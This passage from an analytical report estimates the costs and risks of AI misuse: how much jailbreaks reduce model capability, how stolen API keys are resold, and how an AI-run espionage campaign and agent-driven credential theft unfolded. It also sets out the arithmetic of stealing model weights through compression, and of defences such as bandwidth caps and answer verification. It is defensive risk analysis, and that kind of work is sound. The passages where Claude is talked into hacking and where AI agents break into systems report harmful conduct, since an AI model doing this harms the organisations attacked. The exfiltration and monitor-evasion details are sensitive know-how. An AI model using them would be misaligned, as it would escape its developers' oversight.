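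| Question set | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, normal | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

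Most of the remaining loss for Opus comes from the cloning problems, which need several steps of reasoning. Without them, its average loss would be about 3.5%. The jailbroken Opus still did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak. An attacker who has to choose between a jailbroken strong model and an unrestricted weaker one may therefore be better off with the jailbroken model, despite its loss in performance.

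The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of an older model, while Zhu and colleagues compared newer models that could understand complicated jailbroken prompts. They also tested different attacks, and in both papers some attacks had almost no tax. But providers can now expect less protection from the tax. Although Cunningham and colleagues saw heavy losses from two attacks, Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models no longer rely on such losses.

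The 7.7% average may not reflect the accuracy lost in a typical successful attack. Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average includes many that an attacker couldn't use. Adaptive attacks can get past those classifiers nearly every time with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers also work at Anthropic, studied only its models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Clymer and colleagues assume that a jailbroken model keeps its full capability. That looked pessimistic beside the older results, but it is now a reasonable starting point for questions that take one answer.

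### Long tasks

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on longer tasks, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as an agent on open-ended biology research, using tools and delegating parts of the work to other agents. It scored 58.6% on average without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks, each tested on 30 tasks, reduced that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The relative loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak.

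Small errors can add up to a loss of this size. If a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task about 61% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the success rate per step to 98%, the model completes the task only about 36% of the time, a 40% drop in successes. This calculation assumes that the model never repairs a mistake, although agents often do. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether compounding errors caused the loss they saw.

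The 40% could be too high or too low. The researchers had adapted jailbreaks made for single questions, and a skilled attacker would probably design one for agents and lose less. But the agents often dropped the disguise that some of the jailbreaks relied on, and a provider watching the whole task would have noticed. An attacker who had to maintain the disguise throughout might lose more.

Such a loss offers less protection when the attacker can recognise a failure. A hacker usually knows whether a break-in worked and can run the agent again if it didn't. If the scores above were success rates, the jailbreak would raise the average number of runs from 1.7 to 2.8, so the tax would add about two thirds to the marginal cost of each task. That isn't much of an obstacle when runs are cheap. But a novice trying to make a weapon may not discover an error until they have spent weeks and materials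 on it, and may never learn which step was wrong.

The margin between the model's ability and the task's difficulty matters too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which shows what a jailbreak with no tax would give an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship when FAR.AI tested it in July, so the change from no successes to success in every completed run took less than five months. If a jailbreak makes a new model only as capable as the previous one, the tax may delay the attacker by a few months, until the next model comes out.

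## Measuring what stolen keys and misused accounts have supplied

Laboratory tests can measure what it takes to break a model and how well the model works afterwards, but not how heavily attackers then use it. Stolen keys give the best evidence of use because the account holder is billed for it.

In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published findings from several such thefts. In one, an attacker with stolen API keys made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. A call is a single request to a model. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the rate was

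500,000 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 17 calls per second

This is a minimum, because the actual number of calls was higher and the actual time was shorter. Each extra hour taken to contain the attack gave the attacker at least 62,500 more calls.

For comparison, an ordinary user makes 500 to 1,000 or more calls a day, according to research by the security company Sysdig that the trade publication MSSP Alert covered in 2024. By that measure, the attacker made as many calls in a third of a day as 500 to 1,000 ordinary users make in a full day. The number of people behind the calls could be much smaller, because an AI agent can make hundreds of calls for one task.

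The rate of calls has varied widely between incidents. Sysdig counted 61,000 calls in three hours one day in July 2024, according to a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. MSSP Alert reported a burst of 80,000 calls in three hours that month and put the bill at $24,000 to $30,000. In 2026 the security company CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 calls pass through one hijacked account in two minutes before throttling slowed them (Business Standard, 2026). In August 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that whole resale services can generate tens of millions of calls a day.

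| Case | Calls | Time | Calls per second | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig, 2024 | 61,000 to 80,000 | 3 hours | 6 to 7 | $24,000 to $30,000 |
| CrowdStrike, 2026 | Nearly 200,000 | 2 minutes | About 1,650 | Not given |
| Google and Mandiant, 2026 | More than 500,000 | Under 8 hours | At least 17 | Nearly $1 million |
| A large resale service (Unit 42, 2026) | Tens of millions | 1 day | 230 or more | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |

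These rates are a poor measure of how much work the attackers got, because calls differ so much in size. One call may be a two-word test of whether a key works, while another may send hundreds of pages to the most expensive model available. If the whole bill in Google's case came from those 500,000 calls, each cost almost $2. The calls in MSSP Alert's account cost 30 to 38 cents each, and Unit 42's figures imply less than five cents per call.

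The $2 figure is an upper estimate, because some of the million dollars may have built up outside the eight hours. Markovic ties the million to the eight hours, but Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, gives the two numbers separately. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google as saying the charges were more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total.

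### From theft to resale

Some thieves find API keys that developers have left in public code. More often, according to Markovic, they use a stolen credential for the victim's cloud account, which is worth more than a single key. Unit 42 describes thieves using such accounts to create new keys, switch on models, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. In several of the Google cases that Sugue covers, the victim had never activated the AI services the thief used. TechRadar reports that one group made extra keys this way and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. So a single theft can yield many keys, and revoking the first one may not end the misuse.

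Attackers also look for model servers that companies have left open to the internet. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a large network of decoy systems to watch for this. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the decoys logged about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems between January and March 2026, and 6.2 million between July and September. Attempts on everything else the network tracks grew by only about 80%. The first attack aimed at an AI system typically reached a new decoy within 107 minutes. These figures show how hard attackers are looking but not how much access they obtained, since one script can make thousands of attempts and get nothing.

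A thief has to check that a key works before using or selling it. Markovic describes a group that did this with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a Pillar Security report, follows open model servers through the whole process.

One set of machines scans the internet for servers that offer AI models. Within two to eight hours, a second set tests which models each one offers and how good the answers are. A marketplace called silver.inc then sells access at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

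Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The count is a poor measure of how much access silver.inc sold, because a session is only a contact with a decoy. Also, by late January 2026, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect AI agents to tools and data.

Resellers then pool their keys and accounts in services that Google calls "LLM mixers" and Unit 42 calls "transfer stations". The software holds many keys, sends each customer's request through one of them and tracks what the customer owes. Unit 42 handled cases in which a leaked credential was in use in such a pool within minutes. In the CrowdStrike case, the requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions, and many appeared to come from a reseller's customers.

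The calls in Google's 500,000-call case supplied Jet Night, a service that sells an "unlimited" plan for about $60 a month. Markovic puts the price of a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250, and Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. At $60 each, Jet Night would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay a $1 million bill. Its customers, though, pay only for a subscription instead of bearing the fixed cost of a compromise. Morin (2026), who works at Sysdig, argues in *LLMjacking* that buyers no longer need any technical skill.

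Pooling doesn't make the supply completely reliable. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the theft and revoked their keys. The reseller in the threat model had to replace keys as fast as victims revoked them, and real resellers apparently can't always do this.

*Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) points to a November report by Amazon's threat-intelligence team in saying that some stolen keys never reach a shop. Some pools contain no stolen keys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers with suspected links to China who tried a script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another such group used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into one supply. Closing one account hardly affects an attacker who has many, unless the provider can also find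 the linked accounts.

### How much of the use is harmful

Many buyers of this access want it for ordinary work. Unit 42 finds that high token costs and regional restrictions have created a market in which transfer stations often serve developers looking for a low price. Some buyers collect a leading model's answers to train their own models. A stolen key doesn't remove the safeguards, so a customer who wants help with an attack still needs a jailbreak or a believable cover story.

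If 1% of the 500,000 calls in Google's case served an attack, 5,000 calls would be harmful, but if the share were one in 10,000, only 50 would be. Unit 42 doesn't estimate the share for the services it studied. An analyst who counts every call as malicious could overstate the number of malicious queries by a factor of thousands.

Volume also matters more for some harms than for others. The novice in the threat model needed about 270 useful answers. At 20 prompts per answer, that is 5,400 calls, or about five minutes of the traffic in Google's case. The novice would gain almost nothing from the rest of the eight hours, while a hacker who wants to probe thousands of computers could use all eight.

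The clearest report of harmful use concerns hacking. Bitsight, a threat-intelligence company, studied thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. It found a seller offering MONST3R-AI, a tool that searches computers for weaknesses on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*). The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending cap and supplies a list of targets.

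The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 computers, or about five on each. Bitsight could not verify the claim, and a finding could be a trivial misconfiguration, so the number doesn't measure break-ins. Pogorelec also writes that the setup sidesteps the provider's safety training, which the stolen keys alone can't explain. The tool may present its scans as authorised security testing, which models often help with, but this is a guess.

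According to TechRadar, one of the thieves in Google's report installed a hidden program that queried a model about its instructions and then ran commands on the victim's system. AWS watched an operator use an exposed model server to direct a team of AI agents on tasks such as guessing passwords and devising cryptocurrency frauds. The operator also set up a chat channel for the agents to share results. In describing that case, Sugue mentions no successful attack.

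Google's May report adds the case of APT45, a hacking group linked to North Korea that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether attack code for them worked. Google judged that the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of attacks without AI. The report doesn't say that APT45 used stolen keys.

Counts of customers are rarer than counts of calls. Pogorelec notes that a 2026 breach of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, exposed the details of roughly 19,000 users. That is a rough indication of demand for such a service, although many of those users may never have attempted a crime with it.

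### One operator and many targets

A single operator can use one compromise against many targets, much as a reseller can sell its use to many customers. Anthropic described the best-known example in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

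Without needing a stolen key, the operators got Claude to cooperate by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own and telling it that it worked for a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. If this means per target, people made 120 to 180 such decisions across the 30 targets.

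The group had to prepare the cover story and the software that directed the agents only once, and could then use them against all 30 targets. Each further target required some model usage, a few decisions and some checking, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret. Not every attack succeeded. If four of the 30 did, for example, the group made seven or eight attempts for each success. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it and banned accounts as it found them.

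Google's case from September 2026 was much shorter. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected criminal who broke into one organisation's cloud systems and then built a team of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, which is more than five a minute even if the total was only 2,000.

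Most of the human effort apparently went into the first break-in and the preparation. The agents fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without help, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own systems. SiliconANGLE doesn't report how many organisations were attacked or how many credentials opened anything valuable, so the case has no success rate to compare with Anthropic's. The case also doesn't establish that attacks now run without people. Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets.

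An intrusion into one of Amazon's decoys suggests how an attack of this sort could obtain its own AI access. The intruder, which AWS believes with moderate confidence was an AI agent, stole fake cloud credentials from the decoy and tested them within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including a request for a key to Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models. If the victim had been real, the intruder could have used that key to run AI models for its next attack at the victim's expense.

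### What the case reports miss

Victims are most likely to notice the thefts that cost them most. A reseller who sends half a million calls through one company's account creates a bill that someone will question. The novice's 5,400 calls, at 30 cents each, would cost about $1,600 over three months, which a large company might never notice. Billing records are therefore least likely to reveal a careful attacker with a single dangerous project. Spending limits also won't stop that attacker if he stays below them.

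Model providers also miss whatever happens outside their services. SiliconANGLE reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running models with published weights inside cloud systems the group had broken into. The owner of the cloud account might notice the computing bill, but no model provider would see the prompts.

Reports of detected misuse rarely show how much the AI added. Hackers collected credentials with ordinary scripts long before chatbots existed, so counting all the stolen credentials as harm from AI would overstate that harm. Measuring the AI's contribution would require comparing the six-hour campaign with what the same people could have stolen in six hours using their older tools, and the Anthropic case with a human team attacking the same 30 organisations. Clymer and colleagues' formula uses this difference between harm with the model and harm without it.

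Almost everyone who publishes these figures sells a related product or service. Pillar, Sysdig and Unit 42's parent company sell protection against this kind of theft, Mandiant sells incident response, and Anthropic and Google sell the models. That is no reason to think the numbers are false, but the companies choose which cases to publish, and a million-dollar bill attracts more attention than a $400 one. The $1 million figure is the top of the range Google reported and would be a bad estimate of the average theft.

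Markovic, Muncaster and Sugue all took their figures from the same Google report, so their agreement shows only that Google published those numbers. Unit 42 is a separate source, and it also describes losses of nearly $1 million. But neither company names its victims, and some victims may have hired one firm while their cloud provider called in the other, so adding the two sets of losses could count the same theft twice.

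## Estimating the risk and yield of stolen weights

Stolen weights leave no record comparable to the bills from stolen keys, which someone eventually reads. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. An analyst therefore has to estimate, without case records, how likely a copy is to get out and how much the thief could do with it.

### What the lack of confirmed thefts is worth

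Suppose five developers have each held valuable weights for four years, a total of 20 developer-years, and nobody has reported a theft. If every theft became public, an analyst could be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.15 thefts per developer-year. If only one theft in five became public, that upper bound would rise to about 0.75. A state that wants to keep using its stolen copy has good reason to stay quiet, so the lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that the rate is low.

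Reports of Chinese companies copying American models mostly describe imitation, not theft of the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) covers a warning from US security agencies about companies that train their own models on a leading model's answers, which doesn't give them its weights.

The leading developers' security is a better guide to the risk than the lack of confirmed thefts. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale, a level meant to stop criminals but not capable states. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its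 August risk report, Anthropic described states that use previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards and said that no frontier developer could stop them.

Moving up the scale would slow companies' own research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), says that companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can access.

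Outsiders have also got into a leading developer's systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) covers a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm. To steal weights, though, an intruder would still have to reach a server that holds them and then get a very large file out.

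### How long the copy takes to leave

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* has a simple model of the last step. It starts once the thief controls a server with unencrypted weights on it. The thief needs the whole file, because part of a model is worth far less than all of it. The time this takes is

days to copy = (model size ÷ compression) ÷ usable outgoing bandwidth per day

Usable bandwidth is the part of the outgoing traffic that the thief can use without standing out. If the owner has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, then

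chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)^days

A thief who can send out 20 gigabytes a day would need 100 days to copy a 2-terabyte (2,000-gigabyte) model. Shrinking the file 16-fold first, to 125 gigabytes, would cut this to 6.25 days. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of finishing would rise from about 37% to 94%. The table shows the same theft with other detection rates.

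| Daily chance of detection | Thief finishes in 100 days | Thief finishes in 6.25 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 94% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 73% |
| 10% | Almost never | 52% |

Raising the daily chance of detection from 1% to 5% almost solves the problem if the weights are not compressed, but a thief who compresses them still succeeds nearly three-quarters of the time.

These figures assume that the break-in has already succeeded, so the analyst has to multiply them by the chance that it does. If an operation has a 5% chance of reaching the weights, the overall chance of theft is 1.8% without compression and 4.7% with it.

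The researchers' example is a 3.6-terabyte model with 1.8 trillion weights, which they compress 32-fold. Assuming a 0.1% daily chance of detection, they estimate that a thief could extract at most about 0.6 gigabytes a day from a service that sends only text. At that rate, the full file would take more than 16 years to steal and the compressed one about six months. If each user also receives one image a day, the full file would take about 118 days and the compressed one less than four. Adding images speeds up the theft more than the compression does, because the thief's traffic can grow with the legitimate traffic.

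The least realistic part of the model is the fixed chance of detection, since a thief who sends data faster is probably easier to notice. If doubling the speed also doubled the daily chance of detection, the thief in the first example would take 50 days at 2% a day. The chance of success would still be about 36%, so speed alone would not help. Compression would still help because it reduces the total amount of data to send, although compressing the data uses the server's computing power and might attract attention. The model also leaves out insiders who can carry a storage device out of the building.

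### How far the weights can shrink

Providers already compress models, commonly two- or fourfold, by storing each weight less precisely. They can't go much further with ordinary methods because the compressed model has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief, however, can accept a file that is useless until further training repairs it.

The researchers tested this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model, briefly retrained it and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

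| Model | Compression | Score before | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | About 8-fold | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | About 14-fold | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | About 28-fold | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | About 5-fold | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | About 7-fold | 70.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | About 11-fold | 70.5% | 48.5% |

The claim of 16-fold compression with little loss rests on the second row, where the ratio is nearer 14. The larger model did much worse, losing about half of its advantage over guessing even at 11-fold compression. But it received only 50 million tokens of further training, against one billion for the smaller model, so the tests can't show whether size or training explains the difference. Even one billion tokens is only about 0.01% of what Qwen2 was first trained on, and a state could train on far more.

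For larger models the evidence is indirect. The researchers compressed Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, 160-fold and found that the restored weights were numerically close to the originals. They did not fully test what the restored model could do, and small numerical errors may still ruin a model's answers. They also did not compress any model near the size of a current frontier model. MMLU questions each require only a single answer, so a compressed model with a good score might fail at long tasks, where small losses build up.

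Even if the 16-fold figure is too high, the thief would still probably succeed. With fourfold compression, which is already normal for serving customers, copying out the 2-terabyte model takes 25 days, and the thief succeeds 78% of the time if the daily chance of detection is 1%. Most of the fall in the owner's chance of stopping the theft comes from the first few-fold reduction in file size. The exception is when the 2-terabyte file is already compressed, since it then has less room to shrink.

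### Slowing the copy down

The simplest defence is a cap on how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed setting this cap close to what customers' answers require. In the worked example, a cap that reduced the thief's usable bandwidth tenfold would lengthen the theft of the compressed weights from 6.25 days to 62.5 and lower its chance of success from 94% to 53%. These figures come from the formula, and the researchers did not test a cap in a working data centre.

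A cap on outbound traffic can't be lower than the legitimate traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* suggests keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, sound and video, which need far more bandwidth than text. The cap on the servers that hold the language model's weights then has to allow for text only.

The paper also reports defences that change the weights themselves, but these were less successful. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress, which adds less than a day in the worked example. Another defence keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together, but the researchers described a way to undo the rearrangement and demonstrated it on one layer of a small model.

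Checking the model's answers has a larger measured effect. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers a thief who controls the server and tries to smuggle the weights out in ordinary-looking answers. A model picks each token partly at random, but the random choices are determined by a starting number called a seed. If the provider records the seed, a second, trusted server can work out what the model should have written and compare it with the answer that was sent.

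Even without tampering, rerunning a query doesn't reproduce the answer perfectly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens could plausibly have come out more than one way. An answer altered to carry other information will contain tokens that the unaltered model would almost never produce, and the check flags those. To stay undetected, the thief has to keep any changes within the small variation that rounding causes.

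The provider can have a trusted server check a random sample of the model's answers. Checking takes less computation than writing because the server reads a finished answer in one pass. On a model with 30 billion weights, the check left the thief less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for carrying out stolen data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200 days.

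The 200-fold figure doesn't apply directly to the worked example, because it assumes that without the check the thief could use all the outgoing traffic. In *Aggressive Compression*, the thief can use at most 10% of the traffic on the accounts involved. Cutting that share to 0.5% would slow the theft of the compressed weights 20-fold, from 6.25 days to 125. With a 1% chance of detection each day, the thief's chance of success would fall from 94% to about 28%. This conversion is rough, since the two papers measure capacity differently.

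A provider would also want to know how many false alarms to expect. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their list of contributions. If this is a rate per token, a provider that checks 100 million tokens a day would get up to a million false flags at the higher rate and 10,000 at the lower one. The higher rate would be hard to manage unless the provider grouped the flags by server or customer before anyone reviewed them.

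The check also depends on the thief not controlling the trusted server, the logs, or the choice of which answers to check. The tests used ordinary chat prompts, and a thief could look for prompts that allow more variation. The check also does not prevent a very fast theft. If 10,000 servers each sent out a ten-thousandth of the weights at once, the alarm might come after the copy was complete.

Forensic watermarks help only after a theft. The owner makes tiny changes to the weights that record where and when each copy was in use, so anyone who examines a stolen copy can tell which data centre it came from. In the compression paper's tests, watermarking one layer took a tenth of a second, and the full record survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. Repairing compressed models in the same paper took far more training, between 50 million and one billion tokens. The tests did not cover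 deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

The owner needs to examine the stolen weights to read such a mark, and a state that runs its copy in private won't provide them. In a forum post on why anyone would steal weights, Banerjee suggests training the model to react to a secret phrase. The owner could then check whether a service runs the stolen model by typing in the phrase. This deters resale and public release more than secret use.

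### What the thief still has to pay for

A thief doesn't have to pay to train a stolen model, but running it takes chips and electricity. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this limits what a theft is worth. Developers can make a model perform better by letting it work longer on each question, which uses more computing power. If each answer takes 100 times as much computing power, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. According to Ord, a thief who wanted to use the model as widely as the leading models are used would spend much more on running it than the developer spent on training it.

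His formula for the total computing used over a model's life is approximately

C ≈ N × D + d × N × I

plus whatever the developer spends on later stages of training. N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, d is the number of questions people ask and I is the number of tokens per answer. The first term is training, which the thief avoids. The second is use, which the thief has to pay for. For a model like GPT-4, Ord takes D as ten trillion tokens and I as 1,000, so use overtakes training after ten billion questions. With 100,000 tokens per answer, it does so after 100 million.

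Few malicious projects need 100 million answers. The novice in the threat model needed 270 answers of 100,000 tokens each, or 27 million tokens, which would cost $135 at RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens. A state that spies on many organisations and needs a million answers of the same length would pay $500,000, a twentieth of the budget for an OC4 operation. If today's models cost ten times as much to run, the novice would pay $1,350 and the state $5 million, which both could still afford.

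Ord's argument is therefore strongest for a thief who wants to replace the developer's whole business or use the model across an economy. Banerjee similarly argues that a state without large numbers of chips is unlikely to make money selling public access to a stolen model, because it couldn't undercut the original provider. But Ord notes in an appendix that the computing needed for longer thinking depends on how many questions people ask, and that someone with a single question can use an enormous amount before the total budget changes much. This applies to a thief with one very hard and very dangerous problem.

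### How many copies a thief could run

The limit is easier to picture as a rough number of copies, where each copy is one stream of work, such as an agent attacking one network. Many streams can share one set of weights in memory, so there can be more copies than chips.

Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it. If one million copies run on 100,000 chips, each chip supports about ten. The estimate is a 2024 forecast, not a measurement, so the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower.

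| Thief's chips | Copies at 10 per chip | Copies if each task needs 100 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

In the last column, a thief with 1,000 chips can run 100 copies at once. That is far fewer than a commercial service with millions of users runs, but it would be enough to keep three agents working day and night on each of the roughly 30 organisations targeted in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

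A thief also needs enough chips to hold the model in memory. If each chip has 200 gigabytes, a 2-terabyte model needs at least ten chips, or three after fourfold compression. A lone user might struggle to get that many, but a criminal group could rent or steal the computing power. Google suspects one group of running published models on cloud systems that the group had broken into, in which case the victims would be paying for the group's inference.

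The limit also loosens over time. Ord cites a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of training a model of given ability. If the cost of running a stolen model fell as quickly, a hundredfold handicap would disappear in a little over three years. The running cost would probably fall more slowly, because part of Ord's figure comes from better training methods, which don't make an existing model cheaper to run. Better chips and serving software would still lower the thief's costs.

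Ord's conclusion also depends on how developers use their extra computing power. He assumes for this argument that training stays at about GPT-4's level and that the gains come from longer thinking during use. He also describes an alternative in which a developer lets a model think for a long time, then trains a new model to reach the same answers directly. The results of that thinking are then in the weights, and a thief gets them without repeating the computation. Developers can do both at once, so an analyst shouldn't assume that stolen weights are losing value.

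Publishing stolen weights would mean that misuse was no longer limited by the number of chips the thief has. If 10,000 people downloaded the model and each had eight chips, together they would have 80,000. The original thief might then account for very little of the misuse. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights because of the diplomatic damage, but mentions activists who might do it on principle.

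### Why the owner can't contain it

RAND writes that the holder of stolen weights has a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The provider's bans and rate limits cannot stop the thief, whose requests never pass through the provider's gateway, and patching the provider's servers does not change the stolen file.

For a jailbreak or a stolen key, an analyst can estimate the total harm by multiplying the harm per day by the containment time. Stolen weights have no containment time, so the harm continues until the thief stops or finds a better model. The owner also has no logs of the thief's queries, so nobody can count them afterwards to correct the estimate.

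The theft can also make the hosted model easier to jailbreak. A thief can test jailbreaks on the private copy indefinitely without losing an account, then try the successful ones on the provider's service. The classifiers around the hosted model aren't part of the stolen weights, so they may still block these jailbreaks, but the thief no longer has to reveal the early attempts to the provider.

### How quickly the advantage fades

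A stolen copy doesn't improve when the developer releases a new model. Its value to the thief depends on how much better it is than the models anyone can download. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, stealing frontier weights gains the thief little.

There is no good measurement of that gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because of their near-frontier performance, their cost and the freedom to customise them. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, puts the American lead over China at six to nine months. This is one person's estimate of the gap between two countries. Chinese companies may keep their best models private, so open-weight models could lag further behind than China as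 a whole does.

Suppose the gap is 7.5 months, the thief starts copying on the day of a model's release, and the daily chance of detection is 1%. The expected advantage is the chance of success multiplied by the months left in the gap when the copy is complete.

| Theft | Days to copy | Chance of success | Months of advantage left | Expected months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100 | 37% | 4.2 | 1.5 |
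| 16-fold compression | 6.25 | 94% | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 16-fold compression, answers checked | 125 | 28% | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Checking the answers cuts the chance of success by 70% but the expected advantage by about 86%, because a slower theft is both more likely to fail and worth less if it works. A thief who takes a model before its release gets a longer advantage, which Banerjee considers one of the better reasons for a state to steal weights, especially if the model speeds up AI research.

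The table measures the thief's lead over everyone else, not the danger. If a published model can do the same harmful task 7.5 months later, the theft adds little harm from then on, but anyone with the hardware can now attempt the task.

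## Comparing one shared break with many separate attacks

A jailbreak that costs $14,200 is expensive for someone with one question, but a reseller whose customers ask a million questions can recover the cost by charging less than two cents per question. An analyst therefore has to divide the cost of a jailbreak by the number of tasks it serves before comparing it with other costs.

### The cost formula

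For n malicious tasks, one shared break costs

shared cost = F + n(m + a/k)

F is the fixed cost of the break and m is the marginal cost of a task. The provider will sometimes ban the attacker's account, so a is the price of a replacement and k is the number of tasks an account completes before the ban. If every task needed its own break, the cost would be

separate cost = n(F + m)

The second formula assumes that someone with a single task finishes it before the provider bans them. Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the saving from sharing, (n − 1)F − n × a/k. When n is large, sharing is cheaper as long as accounts cost less per task than a new break.

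The cheap task is a short exchange with the model, assumed to cost 10 cents. The heavy task is GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in to Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. The two values for F come from FAR.AI's July search costs. The lower, $206, is the cost of finding a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5. The higher, $14,200, is the minimum for models on which the search found nothing. The table leaves out the cost of replacement accounts.

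| Case | Break, per task | Inference, per task | Shared total | Separate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cheap tasks, F = $206 | $0.21 | $0.10 | $306 | $206,100 |
| 1,000 cheap tasks, F = $14,200 | $14.20 | $0.10 | $14,300 | $14,200,100 |
| 100 heavy tasks, F = $206 | $2.06 | $168 | $17,006 | $37,400 |
| 100 heavy tasks, F = $14,200 | $142 | $168 | $31,000 | $1,436,800 |

Sharing cuts the cost of the cheap tasks by a factor of several hundred in both cases. For heavy tasks with a $206 jailbreak, sharing only cuts the total cost by about half, because inference makes up almost 99% of what remains. More tasks wouldn't help much, since sharing can't cut the cost by more than a factor of 1 + F/m, which is 2.2 here. For the same tasks, a $14,200 jailbreak costs nearly as much per task as inference, and it would cost more than inference if the attacker had fewer than 85 tasks.

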